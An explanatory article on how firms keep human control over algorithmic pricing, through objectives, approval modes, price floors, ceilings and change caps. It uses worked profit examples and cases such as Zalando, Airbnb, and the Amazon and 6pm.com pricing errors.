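# Human oversight of algorithmic pricing in firms: overrides, price limits and feedback

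## How firms set prices by algorithm, and where managers come in

Algorithmic pricing is the use of programs to set prices automatically or recommend them. Airlines have priced seats this way for decades, and the practice has more recently spread to hotel rooms, rides, online shops and apartment rents. Chen, Mislove and Wilson estimated in 2016 that a third of the Amazon merchants selling best-selling products probably used pricing algorithms, and Calder-Wang and Kim found rent-setting software in at least a quarter of the apartment buildings in their data as of 2019 (both cited in Spann, Bertini and colleagues, 2024, *Algorithmic Pricing*). Supermarkets are now following. Digital price tags are rapidly replacing paper ones in American grocery aisles, according to Durbin and D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools*, and legislators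 in at least 30 states considered pricing bills in 2026.

Much of the public argument concerns personalised pricing, where different customers see different prices for the same thing. This is separate from dynamic pricing, where the price changes over time with demand or stock. A program can do either, both or neither, as when it calculates volume discounts for business customers.

Many firms that use pricing algorithms still leave managers some control over prices. A manager may choose the algorithm's objective, set limits on its prices, approve or replace a price, or monitor sales and correct the algorithm afterwards. Each of these controls affects the calculation at a different stage.

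### One pricing cycle

Take a firm with one product, which costs it 10 per unit. The cycle begins with input data: past prices and sales, costs, stock, perhaps rivals' prices or the weather. From these the software builds a demand model, an estimate of how many units will sell at each price. Suppose the estimate is 100 − 2p, where p is the price. At a price of 20 the firm would sell 60 units, and every increase of 1 loses two sales. The program also needs an objective. Here it is profit, the margin on each unit times the number of units:

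profit = (p − 10)(100 − 2p)

Optimisation is the search for the price that makes this figure largest. A higher price earns more on each unit but sells fewer units. The two effects balance where 120 − 4p = 0, which gives a price of 30. The firm then sells 40 units at a margin of 20 and makes 800. At 29 or 31 it would make 798, so a small error in the price costs the firm very little.

The firm publishes the price, customers decide whether to buy, and the firm adds the new sales to the data it uses to re-estimate demand. Suppose demand rises to 140 − 2p. At the old price of 30, the firm sells 80 units and makes a profit of 1,600, twice what it made before. But the best price is now 40, at which it would sell 60 units and make 1,800. Until a person or the algorithm updates the demand model, the firm forgoes 200 in profit each period, and a manager may not notice because sales and profit have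 both risen.

Updating is hard because a firm cannot tell from sales at one price how strongly customers react to price. Sales of 80 units at a price of 30 fit the lines 140 − 2p, 200 − 4p and 110 − p equally well, but the best prices on those lines are 40, 30 and 60. Pricing software therefore often experiments. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (2026) describes a simple way to do this. Each seller tries prices around its current one, fits a straight line to the latest batch of sales, and moves part of the way towards the best price on that line. In the example, the firm would try 29 and 31, sell 82 and 78 units, recover the line 140 − 2p and find a target of 40. If it moves halfway each time, it charges 35 next and 37.50 after that. The sellers in the paper maximise revenue rather than profit, and real sales are noisier than in this example. Smaller steps keep prices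 steadier, but the firm takes longer to reach the right price.

The same cycle runs on a far larger scale at Zalando, an online fashion retailer with around 600,000 products on sale at any time across 25 European markets. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that recommends its discounts during sales campaigns. The inputs for each product include its brand, the calendar, and the last ten days of sales, stock, page views and discounts. A demand model uses them to forecast daily sales at each possible discount, and the engineers have constrained it so that a deeper discount never lowers the forecast. To score each discount, the program caps the forecast at the stock available, deducts returns, tax and costs, and adds a value for unsold stock. It then picks the discount with the best score. Because the program treats each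 product separately, it can process the whole assortment in minutes rather than hours, but it ignores customers who switch from one pair of shoes to a cheaper pair.

### Where a person can act

The choice of objective comes before any price exists, and it moves all of them. Zalando's program picks, for each article, the discount d that maximises

LTP(d) + α · NMV(d)

LTP is long-term profit, including the value of unsold stock. NMV is net merchandise value, roughly revenue after returns and tax. The system works out recommendations for several values of the weight α, and managers choose among them after comparing the forecast profit, revenue and average discount. The one-product firm shows how this choice can change a price without anyone setting it directly. With α at zero, the firm charges 30. If its managers set α to 1, so that a unit of revenue counts as much as a unit of profit, the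 best price falls to 27.50, revenue rises from 1,200 to 1,237.50 and profit falls from 800 to 787.50.

Managers can also decide in advance on limits, or guardrails, for the prices the software may produce. For example, a ceiling of 35 has no effect when the software calculates a price of 30, but if demand rises and it calculates 40, the ceiling keeps the price at 35.

Approval and overrides apply to individual prices. A manager who knows that a rival shop closes next week can replace a price of 30 with a higher one before sales data reflect the closure. Zalando kept room for manual intervention to handle events like the 2020 pandemic, and it has run experiments comparing the program's discounts with ones that managers had adjusted by hand.

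Monitoring is the last step in the cycle, when people compare the software's forecasts with what happened. Checking forecast accuracy alone can miss problems. Birr and colleagues trained two demand models on simulated sales and found them about equally accurate. But when the optimiser used the first model to choose discounts, the predicted short-term profit was 115% of what perfect forecasts would have brought, and the actual profit was 93%. With the second model, the figures were 94% and 92%. A manager who approves prices based on forecast profit therefore needs to know how the profit forecast for earlier optimised prices compared with the actual profit.

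### Recommendation, default and full automation

Firms differ in whether the software's prices need a person's approval to take effect. In recommendation mode, the software proposes a price, and the old one stays in place until a person accepts the new one. In default mode, the software's price takes effect unless a person changes it. Under full automation, prices take effect without individual review, so people influence them only by setting the objective and price limits and by correcting the system later.

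Suppose demand has risen to 140 − 2p and the manager is on holiday. If the software correctly calculates a price of 40, recommendation mode leaves the price at 30 and the firm makes a profit of 1,600, compared with 1,800 in default mode. If the software instead wrongly estimates demand as 110 − p, it calculates a price of 60. Default mode then sets the price at 60, and the firm sells 20 units and makes 1,000, while recommendation mode still makes 1,600. The safer mode depends on whether inattention or bad estimates are the bigger problem.

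Airbnb has offered both modes using the same machine-learning model, according to *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2020). Price Tips, launched in June 2015, suggests a price for each night, which the host must accept manually. Smart Pricing, launched that November, applies the recommended prices automatically once a host switches it on, within constraints the host has set. In an earlier version of their paper, Spann and colleagues cite a study by Zhang, Mehta, Singh and Srinivasan in which only 22.5% of properties had adopted the algorithm.

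Delta Air Lines describes its pricing software as working in recommendation mode. *Delta Air Lines Responds to Concerns Over AI Pricing Practices* (Wessler, 2025) reports that the airline called the software "a decision-support tool" for analysts in 2025, after three US senators asked whether it would use AI to set individual fares. Delta gave this description under political pressure, and it does not show how often analysts reject the software's recommendations.

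*Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (Miroshnichenko, 2026) models a person who either accepts the software's recommended price, with a probability that depends on the circumstances, or sets a different one. Pricing is under full human control when that probability is zero and fully delegated to the software when it is one. A firm whose managers accept every recommendation therefore has a fully automated system, even though they still approve each price.

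Speed and scale push firms towards automated pricing. Spending ten seconds on each of Zalando's 600,000 products would take one person about 1,670 hours, or more than 200 working days, and during sales campaigns prices may change daily or more often. Delta has tens of millions of fares on sale at any time. In physical shops, labour used to limit how often prices changed. A chain of gift shops that Spann and colleagues studied changed its prices only twice a year, largely because of the work involved in setting new prices and printing the tags. Digital labels removed much of that work. When prices change this often, people can look closely at only a small share of them and have to influence the rest through rules and samples.

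### What pricing managers worry about

Spann and colleagues also surveyed 83 pricing managers and report the results in the January 2025 revision of their working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research. They dropped ten incomplete responses and two inconsistent ones, which left 71.

About two thirds of the respondents (67.6%) worked for firms that used pricing algorithms for at least some products. Nearly half of the firms with algorithms changed prices quarterly or less often, so rapid repricing was less common than the examples above suggest. A person could still check every price at such a firm if its product range were modest.

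Managers who saw pricing algorithms as black boxes, as untrustworthy or as a threat to their control over prices tended to work for firms that used them less. Managers at firms without algorithms rated the advantages more highly than users did, so ignorance of the benefits does not seem to explain the lower use. The researchers' interviews with five pricing executives also suggest that managers worry about opacity and control. Kevin Bright, formerly head of pricing in Europe at the consultancy McKinsey, said that most models are simpler than they could be because decision makers want to see the variables they would have used themselves. If he is right, firms already give up some accuracy to keep managers' support.

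These results call for caution, partly because the respondents were volunteers, invited through a platform for pricing professionals and the researchers' own LinkedIn accounts. Most worked for large, long-established companies that sold less than a quarter of their goods online. Even if the 71 respondents had been a random sample, the 67.6% figure would have a margin of error of about eleven percentage points either way. The link between worry and use is also only a correlation. Worried managers may resist the software, or working with it may ease their worry. The scale for use ran from in-house software through purchased software and rules followed by hand to no algorithm, so it measures the kind of system a firm has more than how heavily the firm relies on it.

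One survey question covered how closely managers were involved in pricing. The answers ranged from not at all, through only writing the rules, spot-checking and adjusting, and making the final decision on each suggestion, to pricing without any algorithm. Spann and colleagues did not publish the breakdown, so the survey doesn't show how common each of the three modes is.

### Four recommendations

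Before co-writing the survey, Bertini and Koenigsberg (2021) advised firms in this position in *The Pitfalls of Pricing Algorithms*. They argue that customers read meaning into price changes, and that a program built to maximise profit can unintentionally damage a brand. They base their four recommendations on company cases, so the advice is informed judgement rather than tested policy.

They recommend that a firm first find a suitable use for the algorithm and a narrative that explains the benefit to customers. According to a summary by the accounting scholar James R. Martin, their example is IKEA, which developed an algorithm that rewarded customers for the distance they had travelled to the store. Next, the firm should name an owner who supervises the system and is accountable for it. When United Airlines replaced its fixed mileage tables with algorithmic pricing in 2019, it gave this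 role to the group that ran its loyalty programme, whose staff would hear from unhappy customers anyway.

The third recommendation is to set limits and monitor them. Walt Disney World introduced algorithmic ticket pricing in 2018 but kept single-day prices from varying greatly with the season, whatever the demand. People use the word "guardrail" loosely for such limits. *The problems with pricing algorithms*, an article on the website of Esade, Bertini's own business school, gives the example of a 10% discount for buying six months ahead, which is a pricing offer and would not limit what the software charges on the day.

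Finally, managers should override the algorithm when necessary, which can mean adjusting it or temporarily suspending it. Bertini and Koenigsberg would give that power to the system's owner, and they have emergencies in mind. Their article opens with the terrorist attack of June 2017, when Uber's fares around London Bridge jumped by more than 200%.

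## Limits on price levels, price changes and price gaps

Suspending an algorithm in an emergency works only if someone notices the emergency in time. Limits apply even when no one is watching, and they bind when the software would otherwise have gone past them.

### The main types

The simplest limits are a floor and a ceiling on the price itself:

p_min ≤ p ≤ p_max

*A Note on Optimal Product Pricing* (2025) points out that a price floor sets the minimum profit on each unit, or the maximum loss if the floor is below cost. If a unit costs 10, a floor of 12 guarantees a margin of at least 2, while a floor of 8 lets the firm clear old stock without losing more than 2 on each item. Price ceilings more often protect a firm's reputation. The online fashion retailer Rue La La limited how far its pricing program could raise prices because it wanted to keep its image as a good-value shop, according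 to the trade publication Supply Chain Digest.

A limit on price changes compares the new price with the old one:

(1 − c) · p_old ≤ p_new ≤ (1 + c) · p_old

If price changes are limited to 10% and the old price is 30, the new price must lie between 27 and 33. One reason for such a limit is how customers react to price changes. Mark Billige, who runs the pricing consultancy Simon-Kucher, told Spann and colleagues that customers mostly complain that a price is higher than yesterday's or higher than what someone else paid, and seldom that it is too high in itself. Spann and colleagues suggest limiting price rises when demand is unusually high, since shoppers may accept a rise that covers higher costs but resent one that does not. Firms can set different limits for rises and cuts, and rules that restrict cuts more than rises became an issue in the antitrust case over RealPage's rent-setting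 software.

Firms also limit price changes because a demand model is least reliable far from the prices they have already tried. *A Note on Optimal Product Pricing* shows how to apply the limit to the sales forecast instead of the price, so that predicted demand changes by no more than 20%. A firm with demand of 100 − 2p, where p is the price, sells 40 units at a price of 30. The limit keeps the forecast between 32 and 48 units, so the price must stay between 26 and 34. If customers reacted twice as strongly to price, with demand of 160 − 4p, the permitted range would narrow to 28–32. A percentage cap on the price would allow the same range in both cases.

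A firm can also limit the total of all price changes across its product range, as in *Constrained Pricing in Choice-based Revenue Management* (2025). If the limit is 20, the software could change one price by 20 or twenty prices by 1 each, depending on which changes bring in the most revenue.

Gap limits connect the prices of different products, or of the same product in different places:

p_premium ≥ 1.1 · p_standard

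|p_shop − p_online| ≤ g

Without the first rule, software that prices each product separately might charge more for the standard version than for the premium one. The second rule deals with a common problem for retailers that sell both online and in shops. Shops cost more to run, so the software may calculate a higher price for them. Research cited by Spann and colleagues suggests that customers may not accept the difference. Spann and colleagues advise firms to take account of the largest gap customers will accept.

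Price endings need a different kind of formula, because the software has to choose from a list. *Optimization Beyond Prediction* (2016) gives each permitted price a switch, z, that is either 0 or 1. With three permitted prices, the rule is:

p = 29.99 · z₁ + 34.99 · z₂ + 39.99 · z₃, where z₁ + z₂ + z₃ = 1

Only one switch can be on, so the price always comes from the list. This restriction can have little effect on profit. If the best price lies between 29.99 and 39.99, a permitted price is never more than 2.50 away, so a firm that loses two sales for each price increase of 1 gives up at most 12.50 in profit.

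Finally, a firm can limit the number of price changes, for example to two a week for each product. *Optimal Pricing under Logit-Based Choice Model* (2026) limits how many products change price at once, on the grounds that each change costs money. Digital price tags lower that cost, but customers may still see frequent changes as unfair.

### Optimising within limits or clipping afterwards

A firm can build its limits into the optimisation, so the software searches only among permitted prices, or it can let the software search freely and then move any forbidden price to the nearest permitted one. The second method is called clipping.

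For a single product, clipping the best price to the limit usually gives the same result as choosing the best permitted price. If the best price is 40 and the ceiling is 35, profit rises as the price increases to 35, so both methods set the price at 35. The results can differ when a limit connects two prices.

Suppose a firm sells the same product in a shop and online, at a unit cost of 10 in both. Demand at price p is 140 − 2p in the shop and 100 − 2p online, so the most profitable prices are 40 and 30, and total profit is 2,600. The firm wants the prices to be no more than 4 apart. Cutting the shop price to 34 satisfies this rule but lowers profit by 72. Optimising both prices under the rule gives 37 in the shop and 33 online and lowers profit by only 36, because two small departures from the most profitable prices reduce profit less than one large one. However, online customers then pay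 3 more than without the rule, so a limit adopted for fairness can raise the price some customers pay.

Clipping can also break a rule that the optimiser has just satisfied. Suppose the firm has promised never to charge more than 31 online, and the optimiser, which doesn't include this ceiling, chooses 37 in the shop and 33 online. If a separate program then cuts the online price to 31, the gap widens from 4 to 6 and breaks the gap limit. An optimiser with both limits built in would have chosen 35 and 31, for a total profit of 2,548.

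Building limits into the optimisation requires extra computation. A limit on the number of price changes is hard to handle because the software has to decide which products to change as well as by how much. *Optimal Pricing under Logit-Based Choice Model* compares three methods on artificial problems with this limit. One did not finish most of the problems within an hour, and its typical answer could still have been about 3.5% short of the best result. Clipping prices after the optimisation takes almost no time and provides an independent check, since a limit inside the optimiser may fail along with it. Firms can therefore sensibly use both, putting the commercial rules in the optimisation and running a crude final check on every price before it goes out.

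### What a 10% cap costs and saves

Suppose last week's price was 30 and demand has jumped from 100 − 2p to 140 − 2p, so the most profitable price is now 40. The firm caps price rises at 10% a week, so it charges 33, then 36.30, then 39.93, and reaches 40 in the fourth week. Each week's profit is 2 × (40 − p)² below the maximum, for a total loss of about 125 over the first three weeks. If the firm also allowed only one price change every two weeks, the rise would take twice as long and the lost profit would be about 251.

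Now suppose demand never changed, and the jump came from a faulty sales file. The best price is still 30, so every step towards 40 loses money.

| Week | Price under the cap | Profit given up if the jump is real | Profit lost to a data error, with the cap | Profit lost to a data error, without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.00 | 98.0 | 18.0 | 200.0 |
| 2 | 36.30 | 27.4 | 79.4 | 200.0 |
| 3 | 39.93 | 0.0 | 197.2 | 200.0 |
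| Total | | 125.4 | 294.6 | 600.0 |

If nobody finds the error, the cap saves about 305. Most of that comes early, because by the third week the capped price has nearly caught up with the wrong one. The cap gives a manager time to check whether the jump is real, and it is worth more if the manager does so. In this example, one week's sales are enough to tell, because at a price of 33 the firm sells 74 units if the jump is real and 34 if it is not. The manager can then lift the cap or correct the data. With this check, the cap costs 98 when the jump is real and saves 182 when it is an error, so it saves money on average only if more than about 35% of such jumps are errors.

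That condition is hard to meet, and a firm with clean data might do better without a cap this tight. The cap is more useful against large errors. If a misplaced decimal point made demand look like 1,000 − 2p, the software would calculate a price of 255. Nobody would buy, and the firm would lose its weekly profit of 800. Under the cap, it would charge 33 in the first week and lose only 18. A cap can also raise profit without any data error, if the manager knows something about demand that isn't in the model.

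### Limits at gift shops, Airbnb and Zalando

Spann and colleagues studied 225 gift shops in museums, zoos and aquariums in the United States and Canada. Once digital price tags made frequent changes practical, managers added limits to the optimisation. They set minimum and maximum prices, restricted overnight changes, limited the gaps between comparable products, took price endings into account and set rules on how often prices could change each week. These limits let them automate pricing without giving up control of it.

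The published results show that prices changed more often as shops adopted the tags in more of their product categories, but not what the limits cost or saved. The data came from Evo, the consultancy that supplied the system, and Fabrizio Fantini of Evo co-wrote the paper.

In Airbnb's Smart Pricing, the host sets the price limits and the platform supplies the software. This division makes sense because the host knows the cost of cleaning and the effort each booking takes, and the platform does not. Spann and colleagues point out that platforms usually earn a share of sellers' revenue, which gives them a reason to recommend the price that maximises revenue rather than profit. If demand is 100 − 2p at price p and each booking costs the host 10, revenue is highest at a price of 25 and profit is highest at 30. The host could set a floor of 30 and earn a profit of 800 instead of 750. Holtz and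 colleagues, two of whom worked at Airbnb, write that its recommendations aim to serve each host's own objectives. If so, the floor would raise the price less often, but it would still protect a host whose costs are unusually high.

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes the weekly pricing system that the retailer Zalando uses outside sales campaigns. For each product in each country, the system forecasts demand at 15 possible discounts between 0% and 70%, and an optimiser picks the one that should bring the most profit, given a revenue target. The system's limits, which the company calls "safety guardrails", include a maximum discount and a maximum price change from one week to the next.

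These two limits exist because the forecasts are uncertain. Only a small share of Zalando's products sell in large numbers in any given period, so the system often has little evidence of what a deep discount would do. An optimiser makes this worse because it chooses the discount with the highest forecast profit, and some forecasts are high only because they are wrong. Keeping the new price near the old one reduces the chance of acting on such a mistake.

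Other limits apply to whole countries. Gouttes (2024), in *Setting optimal prices during a sales event steered by humans*, lists revenue, profit and the average discount as targets that Zalando sets for each country. The average discount counts products by their sales:

average discount = Σ (full price − price charged) × units sold / Σ full price × units sold

If a shop sells 30 pairs of shoes at 80 instead of 100, and five coats at their full price of 200, its average discount is 15% (600 off a full-price total of 4,000). Managers can control discounting across a whole market by requiring this average to stay within a range, without setting individual prices. But the rule makes each product's price depend on the others, because a deeper discount on shoes leaves less room for one on coats.

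### When limits conflict

Two reasonable limits can conflict and leave no permitted price. Suppose the price is 30, a cap limits increases to 10% a week, and a floor keeps the price at or above unit cost. If the supplier raises the unit cost to 34, the floor requires a price of at least 34, but the cap allows at most 33. A firm that gives the floor priority charges 34, and its customers face an increase of about 13%. A firm that gives the cap priority charges 33 and loses 1 per unit for a week. The firm has to decide beforehand which limit takes priority, or the outcome will depend on the order in which a programmer wrote the rules.

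Limits can also combine to freeze a price, even when they don't contradict each other. If the permitted prices are 29.99, 34.99 and 39.99, and the 10% cap also applies, a price of 29.99 can rise no higher than 32.98. It can't reach 34.99, so it never moves. If demand has jumped to 140 − 2p, this costs the firm about 200 a week for as long as demand stays high, although either limit alone would cost it little.

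Firms can rank limits by making some hard, so that they always hold, and others soft, so that the software can break them at a penalty. *Tricks from the Trade for Large-Scale Markdown Pricing* (Streeck, Gellert and colleagues, 2024) explains how Zalando's weekly system does this for around 500,000 articles in 14 countries. Restrictions on a single article's prices are hard, while the 48 limits on average discounts (24 lower bounds and 24 upper bounds) are soft.

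The program first prices each article as if the country limits did not exist. It then checks each country's average discount. Where the average is too high, the program adds a penalty that makes discounts there less attractive, and prices every article again. It repeats this for 10 to 15 rounds, adjusting the penalties each time. If no set of prices could satisfy a limit, its penalty would keep growing, so the engineers set a maximum.

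Even then, the prices often break some limits. In a last step, the program chooses a combination of the prices it calculated for each article in earlier rounds, balancing lost profit against broken limits. To make the two comparable, it scales the profit by the highest profit from those rounds and each violation by the range observed for that limit. The ranking of limits therefore acts as a set of weights, so a country can miss its target slightly if meeting it would cost too much profit.

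A single round takes 150 to 700 processor hours, spread over a large cluster, and managers expect results within about three hours of setting their targets. How well the program searches in that time affects profit. In simulations from eight starting dates, Streeck and colleagues found that a better way of choosing the penalties raised long-term profit by an average of €3.4 million a week, with gains ranging from €0.2 million to €6.2 million. Both versions used the same company limits, so some of the lost profit that a firm blames on its limits may instead come from a poor search within them.

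### Pricing errors that a limit would have caught

In 2011 two Amazon sellers offered new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology textbook, for millions of dollars. The biologist Michael Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, worked out why by checking the prices each day. One seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, apparently to undercut it slightly. The other set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's, perhaps because it did not own a copy and would have had to buy one to fill an order. The product of the two factors is 1.268, so both prices rose by about 27% a day. The higher price peaked on 18 April at the figure in Eisen's title. The next day one seller dropped its price to $106.23, and the other followed to $134.97.

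A price ceiling would have stopped this spiral. At 27% a day, a price of $135 takes about 51 days to reach $23.7 million, but it passes $200 on the second day. A ceiling on one seller's price would have been enough, because the other's price would have settled at a fixed multiple of it. A 10% weekly cap on increases would only have slowed the spiral, and the price would still have roughly doubled in those 51 days.

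On the evening of 12 December 2014, RepricerExpress, a program that adjusts sellers' prices on Amazon to keep them competitive, set prices in Britain as low as one penny for about an hour. According to *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (Channel 4 News, 2014), the video games retailer Go2Games shipped goods worth £10,990.78 for which customers had paid £146.59. *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (Fortune, 2014) described the cause as a self-reinforcing loop of price cuts, but Channel 4 News reported on the same day that the cause was still unclear. Amazon cancelled most of the orders, but this did not help sellers whose goods had already left the warehouse.

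The missing limit was a minimum price for each product. A minimum stored in the repricing software might have failed along with the software, but one held by Amazon would have blocked the wrong price when it arrived. EcommerceBytes reported in *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch* that Amazon was about to introduce such a rule. The week before, Amazon had told British sellers that from 14 January 2015 they could no longer opt out of all its price-error checks and would need to set a minimum and maximum price for each product. For products without these limits, Amazon would apply its own default rules and deactivate a listing when it detected a likely error.

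In the third case, the limit itself was wrong. The error occurred in May 2010 at 6pm.com, a discount site owned by the shoe retailer Zappos. In a statement reprinted in Consumerist's *Zappos Eats $1.6 Million In Pricing Snafu* (2010), Zappos's chief executive, Tony Hsieh, explained that staff had left out a few symbols when coding a new pricing rule, which capped the price of every item sold only on 6pm.com at $49.95. The error lasted from midnight until about six in the morning, according to The Register's *Zappos.com's little sister loses $1.6m in pricing cockup* (2010), and the company honoured the orders at a loss of more than $1.6 million.

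A price floor at cost would have prevented most of that loss if it took priority over the ceiling. In a statement quoted in Silicon Valley Watcher's *How to turn a $1.6m lemon into lemonade*, the company attributed the loss to selling so many items "so far under cost". More simply, the company could have tested the new rule on the previous day's prices before switching it on, since a ceiling that suddenly lowers prices across a large part of the range is probably a mistake.

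### How to tell that a limit is wrong

Counting how often a price limit binds is the easiest way to check one that has been in place for years. The firm has to record both the price the software would have charged without the limit and the price it did charge. *Estimating profitable price bounds for prescriptive price optimization* (2025) describes a trade-off in which the firm misses opportunities if the range is too narrow, and the software may propose unrealistic prices if it is too wide.

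How often a price limit should bind depends on its purpose. A $200 ceiling on a textbook that normally sells for $135 exists to catch errors and should almost never bind. If it binds every week, either the market has changed or something is broken. A limit on the gap between shop and online prices reflects a commercial choice, so it can be expected to bind often. But a limit that binds nearly all the time is in effect setting the prices, and the firm should ask whether it would choose those prices directly. Zalando had a similar problem in its sales campaigns, where pricing used to aim for a target average discount and accounted for profit and revenue only indirectly. Birr and colleagues judged this clearly suboptimal and made profit and revenue the explicit objective.

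A firm can estimate how much a limit costs by calculating how much forecast profit would rise if it relaxed the limit slightly. The count does not measure this. In the example of the 10% cap, raising the price from 33 to 34 in the first week would add 26 to profit. By the third week, relaxing the cap would add almost nothing, although it still binds. A limit that costs a lot of profit on ten products deserves more attention than one that binds on a thousand at almost no cost.

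However, these figures come from the same demand model whose errors the limit is meant to guard against, so a false jump in demand makes the cap look as expensive as a real one does. Comparing forecasts with actual sales helps to separate the two. If a cap has held prices down for several weeks and sales have matched the forecasts at those prices, the model is probably right and the cap too tight. If sales have fallen well short, the model has overestimated demand and the cap has kept it from setting prices too high.

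Firms can also base limits on past prices. *Interpretable Price Bounds Estimation with Shape Constraints in Price Optimization* (2024) estimates upper and lower bounds from a firm's own pricing history. The raw estimates are unreliable where there are few records, so the method gives more weight to cases with plenty of data and makes the bounds follow a regular pattern. Because such bounds reflect what the firm has done before, they are easy to defend to managers, but they can also preserve old habits. The gift shops' records from the years when they changed prices twice a year would have been very little help in deciding how far a price should move in a week.

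A firm can test a limit more directly by relaxing it for a random sample of products and comparing their profit with that of similar products still under it. This works for commercial limits, such as caps on weekly price changes, where the firm can afford a mistake on a few products. To test a price floor meant to stop products from selling for a penny, the firm can feed false prices into a copy of the system and check whether any get through.

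## When a limit set by a manager improves on the algorithm

A firm that cannot afford such a test can still work out what a limit must do to improve on the software's prices, as Ningyuan Chen, Ming Hu and Wenhao Li did in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022). According to Rotman Insights Hub's *'Don't fire the humans.' Why people are still needed through AI's boom*, they started from petrol stations, where chains use software to price fuel but station managers often know things about the local market that are hard to program. A manager might, for example, insist on a markup of between $0.10 and $0.30 a litre, whatever the software calculates.

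The simplest version of their model has only a ceiling. The algorithm proposes a price X_a, the manager sets a cap X_h, and the firm charges the lower of the two:

price charged = min(X_a, X_h)

Neither the manager nor the algorithm can identify the best price, x*, with certainty. The main assumption is that profit has a single peak, so it falls as the price moves away from x* in either direction.

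### When one cap helps and when it hurts

The firm with a unit cost of 10 and demand of 100 − 2p earns its highest profit, 800, at a price of 30. If the algorithm mistakenly proposes 38, the firm would earn only 672, but a cap of 33 would raise profit to 782. Any cap from 30 up to just under 38 would help, because profit rises as the price falls from 38 to 30.

If demand really has risen to 140 − 2p, the best price is 40, so the proposal of 38 is already a little low. It would earn a profit of 1,792, and the cap cuts that to 1,702. A cap that binds when the proposal is at or below the best price always reduces profit.

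If the cap is below the best price and the proposal above it, the cap may earn more or less than the proposal. With demand of 100 − 2p, a cap of 27 earns 782, more than the proposed price of 38, but a cap of 20 earns only 600, which is less. A cap of 22 earns the same as the proposal, and it is as far below the best price of 30 as 38 is above it. This symmetry holds only when demand is a straight line. If demand is proportional to 1/p², the best price at the same unit cost is 20, and charging 15 earns the same as charging 30, so a manager has less room to set the cap too low.

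In practice the manager doesn't know which case applies. The cap of 33 gains 110 if demand has not changed and loses 90 if it has risen, so it pays on average if the chance of a false alarm is above 45%. More generally:

gain from the cap = average of (profit at X_h − profit at X_a), counting zero when the cap does not bind

A firm cannot calculate this directly, because it observes sales only at the price it charged. Chen, Hu and Li therefore derive a condition that uses the two records separately. If the cap is independent of the algorithm's errors, it is sure to help on average when the algorithm's average loss from overpricing, taken over all occasions, is at least as large as the average loss from charging the cap on the occasions when it is below x*. Suppose the algorithm overprices half the time and loses 40 each time, so its average loss over all occasions is 20. The cap is then sure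 to help on average if the loss from charging it when it is too low averages no more than 20. A cap that is nearly always harmless can still fail if it causes large losses on the rare occasions when it is too low, as with the $49.95 ceiling at 6pm.com.

### Why a fixed cap loses its value as data accumulate

The best fixed cap is x*, with no safety margin, but a manager who knew x* would not need the algorithm. In practice, caps are either too high, so they prevent only the larger errors, or too low, so they do some harm.

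More data make this trade-off worse for the manager. A cap of 33 eventually stops binding if the algorithm's proposals settle at 30, but it costs the firm 98 in every period if they settle at a correct price of 40. Chen, Hu and Li illustrate the point with an algorithm that estimates an unknown quantity by averaging noisy observations. If that quantity is the best price and each observation has a standard deviation of 10, the algorithm's typical error after 25 observations is 2. A cap is then sure to help if, when it is below the best price, it typically falls short by no more than about 1.4. After 2,500 observations the permitted shortfall is only 0.14, and few managers could judge a price that precisely.

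The result assumes that the algorithm's model has the right form and includes everything that matters, that the sales records are accurate, and that the best price is either constant or varies with something in the data. It also assumes that the cap adds no new information, so it doesn't apply to a manager who lowers the cap after hearing that a rival is about to open next door.

Many products never generate enough sales data to reach the long run. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises a field experiment by Kesavan and colleagues (2025) at an American car parts chain. Letting people adjust the forecasts behind an inventory algorithm raised profit by 4.92% on average, and products with short sales histories were among those that gained most. The experiment concerned stock rather than prices, but the result fits the prediction that human judgement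 is more valuable when data are scarce.

Extra records may also fail to bring the algorithm closer to x* if the firm's prices hardly vary. *ACT, WAIT, or EXPERIMENT* (2026) describes a retail pricing system that withholds a recommendation when its estimates are too uncertain. Better analysis of the same sales data removed only part of the remaining uncertainty, and new price variation reduced it further.

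Chen, Hu and Li identify three situations in which the algorithm stays wrong however much data it has, and give conditions under which a simple limit then helps. Rotman Insights Hub presents their work as confirming that people and AI together do better than either alone across a range of uses, which is a broader claim than their theorems support.

### Competitors missing from the data

Consider an algorithm that fits a demand line to the firm's own prices and sales, with no record of what its rival charged. True demand is

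units sold = α − βp + γp′

where p′ is the rival's price and β is larger than γ, so the firm's own price matters more. Chen, Hu and Li look at revenue and leave costs out. Suppose demand is 90 − 2p + p′ for each of two firms. If both charge 30, neither can raise its revenue by changing its price alone, which makes 30 the competitive price, or Nash equilibrium. If the two acted as one company, they would charge 45.

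The trouble starts if the firms' past prices tended to move together. Raising the price by 1 loses two sales when the rival's price stays the same, but if the rival usually raised its price too, some of those customers came back. The fitted line then understates how strongly customers react. If ρ is the correlation between the two firms' prices, and both averaged μ with the same variance, the algorithm's price approaches

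p_a = (α + γμ(1 − ρ)) / (2(β − γρ))

With an average past price of 30, this gives 30 if the correlation is zero, 35 if it is 0.5 and 45 if it is 1. More data only bring the algorithm closer to the wrong price.

The remedy is to use the rival's price as the cap. In Rotman Insights Hub, Chen puts it as a rule for the station manager: take the algorithm's price if it is below the market average, and the market price otherwise. Someone only has to look at the sign across the road, and nobody has to teach the software how much weight to give it. The theorem covers a single rival and assumes that past prices averaged at least the competitive price. Matching then raises revenue unless the rival's price is far below that level. With a correlation of 0.5, the numbers are:

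| Rival's price | Revenue at the algorithm's price of 35 | Revenue after matching |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1,225 | 1,125 |
| 20 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 25 | 1,575 | 1,625 |
| 30 | 1,750 | 1,800 |

Costs make matching a rival's price less attractive. If each unit costs 10 and the price history is the same, the algorithm charges 40, and matching raises profit only when the rival charges between 30 and 40. A firm that matches prices therefore also needs a price floor.

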